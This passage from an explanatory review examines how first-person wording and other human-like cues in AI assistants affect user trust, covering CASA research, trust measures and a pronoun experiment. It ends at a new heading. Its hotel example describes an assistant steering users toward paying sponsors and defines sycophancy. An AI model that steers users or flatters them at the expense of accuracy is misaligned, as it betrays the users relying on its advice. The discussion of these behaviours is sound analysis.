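# Anthropomorphic interface design and user trust in first-person AI assistants

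## What a first-person assistant is and how trust in one is measured

A first-person assistant is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers in conversation and refers to itself as "I". Most have a name and a friendly manner, and some speak aloud. Such features are *cues* for *anthropomorphism*, which means attributing feelings, intentions or a personality to something that is not human. Designers add cues because they make software easier and more pleasant to use. Critics worry that cues also lead people to trust an assistant too much, above all by giving the impression that it is on their side. Three decades of experiments are relevant to that worry, but they vary different cues and measure different kinds of trust, so comparing them requires some definitions.

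Suppose a traveller asks which of two hotels to book. A friendly assistant might answer, "Good shortlist! I'd go for the Miramar. It's four minutes from the station, and I think you'll sleep better there because it's quieter than the Central. Want me to book it?" An impersonal one might answer, "Recommended: Miramar. Four minutes from the station; quieter than the Central. Booking available." Both recommend the same hotel for the same two reasons, but the friendly reply adds the pronoun "I", a stated preference, a thought about the traveller's sleep, a compliment and a question.

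Cues tend to occur together like this, as Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) found in *Dehumanizing Machines*, a study of how to make chatbot text less human-like. Even a line as short as "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" may need to lose the pronoun, the show of empathy and the follow-up question. So if people trust one of the two hotel replies more, an experimenter can't attribute the difference to the word "I".

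### The cues

An assistant's text can include human-like cues such as first-person pronouns and other self-reference, claims of feeling or opinion, a tone, and a conversational format in which the assistant asks the user questions and may show typing dots before it replies. The assistant may also have a voice, a name or a picture. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) gives sample sentences for many of these cues, from the mild ("I'm sad to hear you're not doing well") to claims that no software could truthfully make ("I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger"). A company chooses some cues, such as a name or a voice, but a language model learns from text that people wrote about their own lives, and it can produce claims of feeling that no designer asked for.

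DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the text cues in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*. They collected 395 outputs from 50 sources, mostly news stories and social media posts, in which someone had described a system as human-like or harmful. They annotated every expression that a reader might take as human and sorted the results into 19 types. The types include emotions, opinions, relationships, claims to a body and, less obviously, assertions of a right to privacy. Five "lenses" help a reader spot further cases by focusing on what text can suggest about its source: inner states, a social position, a material existence, autonomy, or skill at communicating.

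Parts of the taxonomy complicate any plan to remove the cues. An assistant that says "I'm just a language model!" is denying that it is human, yet DeVrio and colleagues count the statement as a possible cue because it suggests that the assistant can assess itself. A hedge such as "not quite sure" can suggest the same ability, but it also gives users a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

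The taxonomy lists candidate expressions, but the team annotated generously and did not test which ones change what readers believe. Cheng and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing this by asking 350 people to mark what seemed human-like in 700 chatbot exchanges, with two people reading each. At least one of the two saw something human-like in about 80% of the exchanges. Feelings or opinions were the most common reason (46% of exchanges) and physical actions the least common (18%). Some participants found a reply human-like merely because it was long, so a perfectly neutral control condition may not exist.

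The effect of a human-like cue depends on which other cues accompany it. In the experiments in *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, nonverbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less human, and they helped only when combined with verbal cues or a human identity.

### Why a cue might work

Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed in the 1990s that computers are social actors (CASA), which would explain why a pronoun might matter to users who know they are typing to a program. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) argued that the social rules people follow with each other also apply to computers. Reeves and Nass (1996) summarized this as "media equal real life" and held that it applies to everyone. On this account, the response is automatic because humans evolved in a world where only living things, mostly other humans, behaved socially. A social cue therefore triggers the habit before any belief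 about the machine comes into play. For this reason, Nass and Moon (2000) denied that anthropomorphism could explain their results, arguing that people followed social rules toward computers without thinking of them as human.

The founding experiment, in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, some on the same machine and some on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, much as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found no difference. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to new technology, but less so as it becomes ordinary.

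If so, chatbots may still be in the period when people respond to them socially. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues this and adds that chatbots give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. This is an expectation that the politeness studies can't settle, because the experimenters deliberately had the program call itself "this computer" instead of "I".

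In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a different account, the three-factor theory, in which people infer that something is human-like, mostly without noticing. The first factor is their knowledge of people, which comes to mind first when they try to make sense of something unfamiliar because it is what they know best. The other two factors are motives that strengthen the inference, the desire to understand and predict the thing and the desire for company. Experiments support both motives. In five studies reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues strengthened the desire to understand and predict, for instance by making a nonhuman agent seem unpredictable, and people anthropomorphized more. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment on the desire for company, in which people saw a robot as more human-like after researchers reminded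 them of their loneliness.

The accounts differ about who is susceptible. If Reeves and Nass are right, experts and novices should respond alike, whereas the three-factor theory predicts more anthropomorphism from users who are lonely or confused by what the assistant just did. If the response is automatic, questionnaires can miss it, because participants can truthfully answer that the assistant has no feelings and still treat it as though it did. Telling users they are dealing with an AI might then do little. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) takes the middle position that disclosure leaves the cues in place but may change how users interpret them.

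### The parts of trust

Most work on trust in assistants borrows from research on trust in colleagues and managers. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. They named three grounds for trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Applied to an assistant, ability becomes *competence trust*, the belief that it can do the task or give correct information. *Benevolence trust* is the belief that it means well by the user. Integrity is adherence to principles the user finds acceptable, such as admitting mistakes. A user can trust an assistant on one ground and not another, so our traveller may believe that the assistant knows every hotel in the city and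 still suspect it of taking a commission.

*Perceived loyalty*, which is narrower than benevolence trust, is the belief that the assistant puts the user's interests before those of its maker, operator or advertisers. Questionnaires about trust in colleagues have little need to cover this, because colleagues don't usually act on behalf of advertisers.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make anyone more willing to bring bad news. People also cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a manager would punish cheating. *Reliance*, which means acting on an assistant's output, is also distinct from trust, because a hurried user may follow advice without trusting it much.

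Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that trust in an assistant is justified only if the assistant is competent at what it is supposed to do and aligned with users' values and interests. Its developer must also have the skill, motives and commitments to build such an assistant. Their "alignment" combines benevolence and integrity, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same split between competence trust and alignment trust. By "justified" they mean well-founded on the evidence the user has. This standard is demanding in practice because the developer knows what the assistant optimises for and the user generally doesn't. Users can learn little about this from a warm tone, since a developer with bad motives can add one as easily as a developer with good ones.

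Some philosophers object that trusting software is a category error because software has no motives. On their view, people can rely on software, as they rely on a bridge, but can't trust it. Manzini and colleagues accept that software has no motives and that an assistant can't strictly betray anyone. They reply that users still experience the relationship as one of trust, that developers do have motives, and that these systems are too unpredictable to be compared to a bridge. This seems a sufficient defence of the concept. The objection is a more serious problem for questionnaires, because a participant who agrees that an assistant "cares about me" may mean it literally or may only mean that it is pleasant to use.

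### When cooperation, loyalty and alignment come apart

Suppose the friendly assistant asked about dates, remembered the traveller's dislike of street noise and cut ten hotels to two. The traveller feels that they and the assistant are working toward a shared goal (*perceived cooperation*) and assumes that the ranking serves nobody else (*perceived loyalty*). Suppose also that, as in a case Manzini and colleagues describe, the assistant is designed to favour hotels that have paid for privileged access to users.

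The belief in loyalty is now false. The feeling of cooperation is partly right, since the assistant did do the sorting. It is still unclear how closely the assistant's choices match what the user wants or would choose, which is called *alignment with the user*. If the traveller would have picked the Miramar anyway after a week of research, this choice was aligned, regardless of who paid. If the Central was the better fit and the Miramar was the sponsor, the assistant was *steering*, which means guiding a user toward an option that serves someone else.

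An assistant can be misaligned even if it has no sponsor. For example, an assistant that praises whichever hotel a traveller mentioned first displays *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Users could still perceive it as very loyal. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds what the assistant's competence or loyalty warrants, so an experimenter has to measure the assistant as well as the user to demonstrate it.

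### How experimenters measure trust

Five kinds of measure recur in this literature.

| Measure | What the participant does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Agrees or disagrees with statements about the assistant | Which part of trust a cue changes | Whether the participant would act on the belief |
| Reliance on advice | Answers, sees the advice, answers again | Whether a cue changes decisions | Whether competence, loyalty or haste was the reason |
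| Money game | Risks money on what the assistant will do | Willingness to bear a cost | Whether trust or some other motive was behind it |
| Predicting choices | Guesses what the assistant will choose | The size and direction of errors about alignment | Where the errors come from |
| Spotting bias | Uses an assistant that steers, then reports anything odd | Whether users notice disloyalty | Whether those who missed it were trusting or inattentive |

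Rating scales are easy to administer and can separate the parts of trust more directly than any other measure. Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025) present one validated scale in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that people can't report over-reliance they haven't noticed, and therefore recommend adding behavioural measures that resemble real decisions.

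The usual behavioural measure is the weight a person gives to advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a traveller guesses that a taxi will cost €20, the assistant estimates €40, and the traveller settles on €35, the traveller has moved €15 of the €20 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 means that the traveller ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. Experimenters can't use this number to distinguish trust from overtrust unless some of the advice is wrong, because relying heavily on advice that is always good looks like good judgement.

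Money games give participants more to lose. In the best known, the trust game, a participant hands over money that the partner may or may not repay. Mayer and colleagues had earlier given a warning that applies here, that a person in a situation like the prisoner's dilemma may appear to trust while acting on other motives. When the partner is a machine, it is also unclear who the participant thinks will end up with the money.

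Prediction tasks come closest to testing beliefs about alignment, because they compare what participants expect the assistant to choose with what it does choose. If participants expect the assistant to pick their favourite option 80% of the time and it does so 60% of the time, they have overestimated its alignment by 20 percentage points. This error may come from the interface or from *projection*, which is expecting the assistant to choose as people in general do, or as one would oneself. Researchers can tell whether "I" or a warm tone makes the error larger only if they also vary the interface.

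Tests of whether users notice bias also need a comparison group. Suppose 30% of people who used an assistant that steered them report that something seemed wrong. If 25% of people who used an honest assistant report the same, then most of the first group's reports reflect general suspicion.

Experimenters must also measure human-likeness itself to check that their cues worked. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, used the responses of 373 participants to develop measures of three dimensions: appearance, capacity (to feel, communicate, choose and think) and personality (competence, warmth and morality). They recommend combining direct questions about how human an agent seems with indirect ones about particular traits, because the two measure different judgements. Automated scoring of the text cannot yet replace these questions. In a pilot study with three chatbots,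 *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* found that such scores aligned poorly with people's own ratings.

### Effect sizes, preregistration and correlation

An effect size measures how large a difference is, which a significance test does not. Cohen's *d*, a common effect size, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

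The original politeness experiment compared ten people per group, whose ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The reported statistics convert to a *d* of about 1.6, which is very large. With ten people per group, however, only a large effect, roughly 0.9 or above, could have reached statistical significance. Heyselaar's participants averaged 5.7 in both conditions, with a *d* of −0.03. Given groups of 74 and 58, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.31, which rules out the original effect and even a medium one, but not a small one.

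Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. It matters here because researchers can choose among many measures of trust. The indirect scales of Ischen, Wang and Smit alone have nine subdimensions. If a cue had no effect, testing it against nine independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would give a 37% chance of at least one false positive. Preregistration lets readers check whether the headline outcome was the one the researcher planned to test.

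Correlations between anthropomorphism and trust are common but hard to interpret. In *Who Sees Human?* (2010), Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley found that people who anthropomorphize more in general also place more trust in nonhuman agents. This is a difference between people that would exist even without humanlike design cues. Trust could also cause anthropomorphism, if users who come to trust an assistant then begin to describe it in human terms. Or a third trait may cause both, such as the general propensity to trust that Mayer and colleagues describe. Some of the correlation may also come from the wording of the scales, because a human-likeness questionnaire that covers competence, warmth and morality overlaps heavily with a trust questionnaire that covers ability, benevolence and integrity.

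Researchers can test whether a cue changes trust by randomly assigning people to versions of an assistant that differ only in that cue and comparing their trust. Many papers also claim that the cue changed trust by making the assistant seem more human. Random assignment doesn't establish this, because the experimenter assigned the cue, not how human the assistant seemed to people. A friendly voice, for example, might raise trust just because it is easier to follow.

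## Why assistants say "I" and why some researchers object

In December 2025 the *New York Times* published "Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use 'I'?", an article by its technology reporter Kashmir Hill. Chatbots say "I" partly because language models learn from human writing and partly because of what companies choose to build. The distinction matters because critics can only ask a company to change what it controls.

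### How the first person gets into an answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. People who report an opinion or a mistake usually write "I", so the model learns to continue such passages in the first person. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) quotes Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, as saying that most training data is in the first person. Bryson says a third-person model would have to learn entirely from encyclopedias and similar works.

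Training text is probably only part of the reason assistants say "I". News reports, manuals and computer code rarely use the first person, and a model trained on them can write in any of those styles. Its style depends heavily on the kind of document it is continuing.

In a chatbot, that document is a dialogue. The developer's software formats each exchange as a transcript between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next turn. Speakers in human transcripts call themselves "I" and the other person "you", so the model tends to do the same, even if nobody at the company has asked for it.

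Companies then train the model further to make it a good assistant. People write sample conversations for it to imitate. They also compare alternative answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Many users prefer friendly answers, sometimes even to accurate ones, as Ball notes, so this stage can make the model's answers warmer. *Anthropomorphization of AI* (Deshpande, Rajpurohit and colleagues, 2023) described alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as people want, as part of a push to make AI human-like.

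Anthropic and OpenAI have both described parts of this stage as deliberate. In a 2024 post about Claude's character, Anthropic explained that it had written out the traits it wanted, some of them as first-person statements. Claude generated messages that a user might send, wrote several replies in keeping with a trait and ranked them, and Anthropic used the rankings for training. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in June 2025 that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without seeking emotional bonds. ChatGPT could answer small talk with "I'm doing well", but OpenAI did not want to give it a fictional life story or a fear of death, because that would invite unhealthy dependence. The warmth and its limits are therefore design decisions, while the use of "I" seems to follow from giving the assistant a character.

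Finally, a company can place written instructions, usually hidden from the user, before every conversation. It can use them to name the assistant, set its tone, or request impersonal wording. If the company wanted the traveller in the earlier example to read "Recommended: Miramar", it could largely achieve this with a sentence or two.

### How much the practice varies between products

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found that products built on language models differ in how much they use the first person, which suggests that training text doesn't make it unavoidable. The researchers took 117 questions that real users had typed into chatbots, all asking for advice on buying a physical product. In September 2026 they submitted each question three times to the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and to Google Search, which puts an AI-written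 summary called an AI Overview above some of its results. Of the 836 answers they analysed, 700 named at least one product or brand. The researchers checked a language model's labelling against their own, then used the model to label how each of the 700 presented its advice.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
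| Asks the user a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

All three products use models that learned from human writing, so that writing can't explain a gap as wide as 79% to 7%. AI Overviews may have a low figure because they appear on a search page, but Gemini is a chatbot like ChatGPT. The difference must come from later training or the companies' instructions to the models, although the audit can't show which, or whether either company intended it.

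The figures cover only first-person preferences such as "my pick would be" or "I would recommend". An answer that included "I can't check current prices" but no such preference would not have counted, so Gemini may well say "I" in more than 7% of its answers. ChatGPT was also inconsistent on 21% of the questions, stating a first-person preference in some of its three answers but not in others.

ChatGPT was not clearly the most human-like of the three, because it asked clarifying questions least often, and these are also a conversational cue. Its answers were also more definite, more often naming a winner. A user who trusted ChatGPT's advice more than Gemini's might be responding to the "I", to the word "best" or to neither.

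### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published in 1966, was the first well-known program to say "I" to its users. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's words into a reply. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist and could respond to a user who mentioned being depressed with "I am sorry to hear you are depressed."

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Users assumed the same of ELIZA's questions, although the program had no purpose in asking them. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged a few messages with it. The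 experience helped turn him into a critic of his own field. However, the anecdote concerns ELIZA's whole conversational style, and Weizenbaum did not compare the program with a version that avoided "I".

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, turned the worry into rules for designers. *A nonanthropomorphic style guide* (Shneiderman, 1993) was one of several works in which he opposed human-like wording. In his textbook on interface design, he preferred "You can begin the lesson by pressing RETURN" to "I will begin the lesson when you press RETURN." Both sentences carry the same information, but the first presents the user, not the computer, as the one who starts the lesson. Shneiderman thought that people work better when they feel in control of a tool and responsible for the result, and that presenting a computer as a person gives them a false idea of what it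 can do. He also pointed to commercial failures, such as talking bank machines that customers soon tired of.

Shneiderman's best-known opponent was Pattie Maes of MIT, who debated him in 1997. Maes argued that computers had become too complicated for people to operate every function themselves, so users would need to delegate work to software agents. She was defending delegation more than human-like presentation, and did not think an agent needed a face or a personality. Today's assistants combine the two, but a program can book a hotel for a traveller and report the booking without saying "I".

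Research by Clifford Nass and colleagues raised a different problem for Shneiderman's rules. Nass believed that people respond socially to computers automatically, so deleting "I" might remove one cue but leave the response largely in place. The original politeness experiment seemed to support this, since students were polite to a program that avoided "I".

Nass nevertheless thought that the pronoun could do harm in the wrong voice. In 2000, it was still unclear whether "I" would sound natural in a synthesized voice or jar by reminding people that nobody was there. Nass and Scott Brave addressed the question in *Wired for Speech* (2005) with an experiment that tested recorded and synthesized voices, each with and without "I". The pronoun suited the recorded human voice, but the synthesized voice did better without it. They attributed the result to consistency, arguing that a system with a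 plainly mechanical voice should not be presented as a person. Synthesized voices have since become hard to tell from human ones, so by the same reasoning "I" would now be acceptable in them.

Apple's Siri called itself "I" from its release in 2011, but Apple told outside developers in its guidelines to refer to Siri by name and avoid pronouns such as "she" and "him". When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, many of its answers began with a disclaimer such as "As an AI language model, I", which still used the pronoun that critics disliked.

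### The objections

Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has long studied how people relate to machines, objects in principle to chatbots saying "I". In an interview that Laine Perfas (2026) published as *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, she called the first person "the original sin of chatbots". She argues that there is no "I" there, but that people are biologically wired to respond as if there were, which gives them a false sense of connection. However good the conversation was, the chatbot does not care what happens to the user afterwards. In the terms used earlier, Turkle thinks that saying "I" encourages users to place benevolence trust in a system that can't be benevolent.

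People anthropomorphize many things, including their cars. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), an essay on Turkle's book of the same name, explains why Turkle sees chatbots differently. Turkle thinks the owner who names a car is projecting a personality onto an object that does nothing to encourage it, whereas a chatbot behaves in ways that make people feel heard and even loved. This is a good reason to treat chatbots differently from cars, but a weaker reason to single out the pronoun, because much of the behaviour Turkle describes, such as remembering what the user said last week and soothing any anxiety, could continue without it.

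An exchange between the biologist Richard Dawkins and Claude shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of "I". In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick recounts that Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude. Claude said it was uncertain whether it had any inner life, then described the conversation as "genuinely engaging". After further conversation, including Claude's comments on a novel he was writing, Dawkins told Claude that it was conscious even if it didn't know it. Gleick thinks Dawkins was taken in. Claude's answer used "I" many times, but it also reported a feeling, alluded aptly to a philosophical paper and showed modesty. Any of these might have impressed Dawkins more than the pronoun did.

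A second objection is that "I" can obscure the company behind the product. If an assistant says "I'd go for the Miramar", the recommendation seems to come from the assistant. If the same screen said "Our company recommends the Miramar", the traveller might wonder what the company stood to gain. Schneier on Security's *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots* warns that many users will think of AIs as friends instead of "the corporate-created systems that they are", while those systems collect information about them. Because this objection is about perceived loyalty, it would still apply if everyone knew that the assistant had no feelings.

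Ball describes a case in which professional journalists overlooked the company behind a chatbot. Around the turn of 2026, users were getting Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualized images of real women and girls. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received the stock reply "legacy media lies". But Grok had also posted a message on its X account after a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". The message began by saying "I deeply regret" the incident and ended by saying that xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters reported it as a statement, and other outlets ran headlines saying that Grok had apologized or that xAI was fixing the problem, although the company had announced nothing. Parker Molloy, a writer who collected the headlines, called such framing a gift to technology companies that would prefer not to answer for their products.

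The Grok case shows that a first-person statement can be taken as a company's answer, but the "I" was only part of what misled people. The message read like a press statement, mentioned xAI by name, and came from an account that looked official. A version without the "I", such as "xAI regrets the incident", might have misled even more reporters.

A more specific danger of "I" is that people take the output as testimony. Ball's other example is a copyright complaint against Google, in which lawyers for two publishers quoted Gemini as confirming that a certain novel was in its training data. If a human author admitted to having read a book, that would be good evidence, but Gemini has no record of its training to consult, so its answer is weak evidence whichever pronoun it uses. The publishers' law firm replied that its case rested on long passages that Gemini had reproduced word for word. Uberti-Bona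 Marin and colleagues met the same problem in their audit and were more cautious. They asked ChatGPT which model was answering and treated the name it gave as unverified.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, extend the concern to the way people talk about AI. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, they argue that describing AI systems as learning, thinking or deciding lets large technology companies control the debate over regulation. They want everyone to change how they speak about AI, which would leave the assistant's own wording as it is.

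Others want legislation. The headline of a newspaper column by the Dutch computer scientist Felienne Hermans, *Begin maar eens met het verbieden van AI-chatbots* (2026), proposes starting with a ban on chatbots that present themselves as an "I". The column opens with Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress whom Hollywood agents declined to represent. Opposition was so strong that Norwood's maker now calls the character an "AI awareness project". Hermans cites this as proof that public resistance works. The case also complicates the claim that a human-like front protects a company, because Norwood gave people who feared AI a name to put on their protest signs.

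Some critics object to the whole conversational format, not only the pronoun. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that the format gives users an illusion of control, and it calls for more systems that do not converse at all.

### The defences

The simplest defence is that "I" is clear and short. Jeannette Cooperman, the essayist who wrote about Turkle's book, put the case against the pronoun to ChatGPT and quotes its output in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* (2026). ChatGPT's answers are not evidence of OpenAI's reasons, just as Gemini's are not evidence of Google's training data, but the arguments can be judged on their merits. One was that nobody thinks a satnav is claiming to be conscious when it says "I have recalculated the route." Another was that the alternatives are clumsy: "This language model cannot answer that" is longer and stiffer than "I don't know."

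Cooperman replies that most such sentences don't need a subject. An assistant can write "Try another approach" or "Could you please rephrase that?" This works well for advice and requests, and the impersonal hotel reply quoted earlier omits nothing the traveller needs. It works less well when the user has to know who did something. If an assistant with access to a traveller's email has cancelled a booking, "The booking was cancelled" leaves open whether the hotel, the traveller or the assistant cancelled it. "I cancelled the booking" is clear, though "The assistant cancelled the booking" would be equally clear. Reports of actions will become more common as companies give assistants more tasks to carry out, so the argument from clarity has some force for using "I" in those reports, but it gives little support to sentences such as "I like that idea."

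ChatGPT's output also included the claim that systems from the 1960s to the 1990s often avoided "I" until designers accepted that the first person made interaction smoother. However, ELIZA, the most famous of those early systems, did use "I".

Another defence is that using the first person is honest about how these systems behave. Anthropic made a version of this argument in its 2024 post. Training leaves a model with leanings, whether or not the developer wants them, and presenting the model as neutral hides them. Anthropic therefore wanted users to know that they were dealing with a language model, not a person, and that it was imperfect and had its own biases, so that they would not treat it as an objective source of truth. On this view, "I'd go for the Miramar" is more candid than "Recommended: Miramar" because it shows that the recommendation is one system's judgement.

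In the audit, when asked which phone has the best camera, an AI Overview answered that one model "is widely rated as the best overall camera phone", while ChatGPT named a different one as "my pick right now". The Overview's wording appeals to a consensus that the user can't easily check. ChatGPT's wording avoids that, but "my pick" suggests a settled preference, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated the question. Such changes would soon make a friend's advice less credible, but a user who asks only once won't notice them. The honesty defence is therefore strongest for stable leanings, such as a consistent view on a moral question, and weak for product advice, where ChatGPT uses the first person so freely.

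Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, defend human-like design more broadly. They say researchers have focused on its risks and neglected to ask when, how and for whom it might make a system easier to use or help people trust it to the right degree. This is compatible with much of what the critics say, since a cue that helps someone use a maths program might still mislead someone asking for medical advice.

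### What people in the industry say

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found a good deal of confusion among technology workers, although critics often assume that companies know what they are doing. The four researchers, all at Google, held seven online focus groups in October and November 2023 with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, product managers, designers, writers and policy analysts. Each group lasted about two hours and discussed statements such as "In my work, there are clear guidelines" for designing or assessing human-likeness. Only four participants worked on training models and five more worked for organizations with their own generative AI products, so most spoke as early users or as people who had to deal with the technology's effects, and the study can't show why OpenAI or Google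 made a particular choice.

The participants did not agree on what "humanlike" meant. They mentioned the back-and-forth of a conversation, the ability to understand ordinary language, apologies, humour and surprising skill at a task. One thought ChatGPT's comma errors made it seem more human because people make the same ones. Díaz and colleagues did not include the first-person pronoun among the main sources of human-likeness they drew from the discussions. An engineer asked how anyone could write guidelines for a humanlike AI when being human is so hard to define.

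Some participants liked the results. A content manager valued revising a text in small steps, as with a colleague, which is close to what this literature calls perceived cooperation. But the same person said that an assistant that "just answers like a person" makes errors harder to detect, because the answer sounds good and a careless reader will accept it. A machine-learning engineer who had received a dangerously wrong computer command considered accuracy far more important than human-likeness and found the human-like manner misleading. These worries are mostly about competence trust, since the participants were more concerned that people would believe a wrong answer than that they would mistake a product for a friend.

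One designer also described pressure from superiors, who favoured human-like features even though the company's own research had found little demand for them among users, at least in the system's output. This is one person's account of one company, and it seems to conflict with Ball's observation that many users prefer friendly AI. Both could be right, since people may enjoy a friendly answer without having asked for one.

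Many participants wanted clearer rules. England's Department for Education has since issued guidance that conversational AI tools for learning should not refer to themselves as "I", a rule that is easy to follow. The aim is to stop children from forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. In *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, Hills and Henkel (2026) doubt that a rule about wording will achieve this. When Henkel's team built Rori, a maths tutor that children use through WhatsApp, they focused on keeping conversations about maths and passing any worrying message to an adult. Hills and Henkel also cite a recent experiment in which replacing "I" with "The system" made no difference to how human-like or trustworthy adults found a chatbot.

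## What the word "I" changes by itself

A rule against "I" assumes that the pronoun affects users. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested this by presenting the same answers with and without "I" to 2,165 American adults aged 18 to 90. On the whole, people found the program no more human-like or trustworthy when it called itself "I". However, the change in wording was very small, and another experiment from the same year suggests that the pronoun may matter more when it introduces a doubt.

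### The same answers with a different pronoun

Participants clicked a button to ask 20 scripted questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Typing dots appeared for a second and a half, followed by a prewritten answer in a speech bubble. Every answer began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half. The rest of the answer was identical. Half of each group also heard a computer-generated female voice read the answer aloud, which made four groups of about 540 people.

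After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be if the information were wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness on a five-point scale. They also rated it on five scales that formed an anthropomorphism score: fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, artificial to lifelike, and incompetent to competent.

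The pronoun had no detectable effect on the anthropomorphism score or on overall trustworthiness. It also had no detectable effect on accuracy, risk or checking when averaged over the five topics. With about 1,080 people per pronoun, an experiment has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.12, which is well below the conventional "small" effect. So if this wording made the system seem more human, it did so only very slightly.

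Using "I" changed participants' ratings on two topics. They rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky when the system used "I", but answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication, where the answers were detailed, but may have made the career answer sound like one person's opinion.

These effects were small. The published coefficients imply that "I" raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 10% for medication and lowered them by about 8% for careers. By comparison, the odds were about twice as high for career answers as for medication answers, regardless of the pronoun.

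The accuracy results may also be less certain than the paper reports. Each topic had four questions, so the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, should be similar across topics. In the published accuracy results, they are 0.02 for health but only 0.0045 for medication, careers and travel. In the risk results, they are 0.02 for every topic. If 0.02 is also correct for accuracy, the medication and career effects are only borderline significant, although the paper reports both at p < 0.001.

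The risk ratings don't have this problem, but they are hard to interpret as a measure of trust. Participants rated how risky it would be *if* the system had got the information wrong. That measures the stakes, since a wrong antibiotic dose is equally dangerous whether or not the system says "I".

Cohn and colleagues nevertheless recommend that designers consider alternatives to "I", citing the medication result. One topic seems like weak support for that recommendation when the effect for careers went in the opposite direction. The pronoun also didn't make people less willing to check medication answers elsewhere, which is the change that would worry a doctor most.

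### How weak a test one word is

The experiment changed one word at the start of answers that often ran to 20 or 30 words, and it repeated the same opening 20 times. Cohn and colleagues suspect that participants stopped reading the opening. The rating questions may have made the difference even less noticeable, because all three called the program "the system", so a participant in the "I" group read that phrase 60 times and "I" 20 times.

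The impersonal version was also fairly human-like. It kept the speech bubble, the typing dots and the conversational "Here's", and the verb "found" still implied that the system had looked for something. The experiment compared two mildly conversational programs, neither of which resembled the bare "Recommended: Miramar" of the hotel example.

The pronoun adds little to "Here's what I found", which only reports the result of a search. It introduces a preference in "I'd go for the Miramar" and a feeling in "I'm sad to hear that". Critics such as Turkle worry about these last two kinds of sentence, and first-person preferences are common in ChatGPT's product advice. The null result therefore counts against the claim that the pronoun alone makes people see a program as a person, but it leaves open what effect a first-person preference has.

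The experiment also provides little evidence about perceived loyalty. None of its questions covered whether the system meant well or whose interests it served, and someone asking how hot to cook chicken has little reason to wonder about either. Participants did not have to act on the answers, so the experiment did not measure reliance. Its results are mainly about competence trust.

### Why people who saw a human also trusted more

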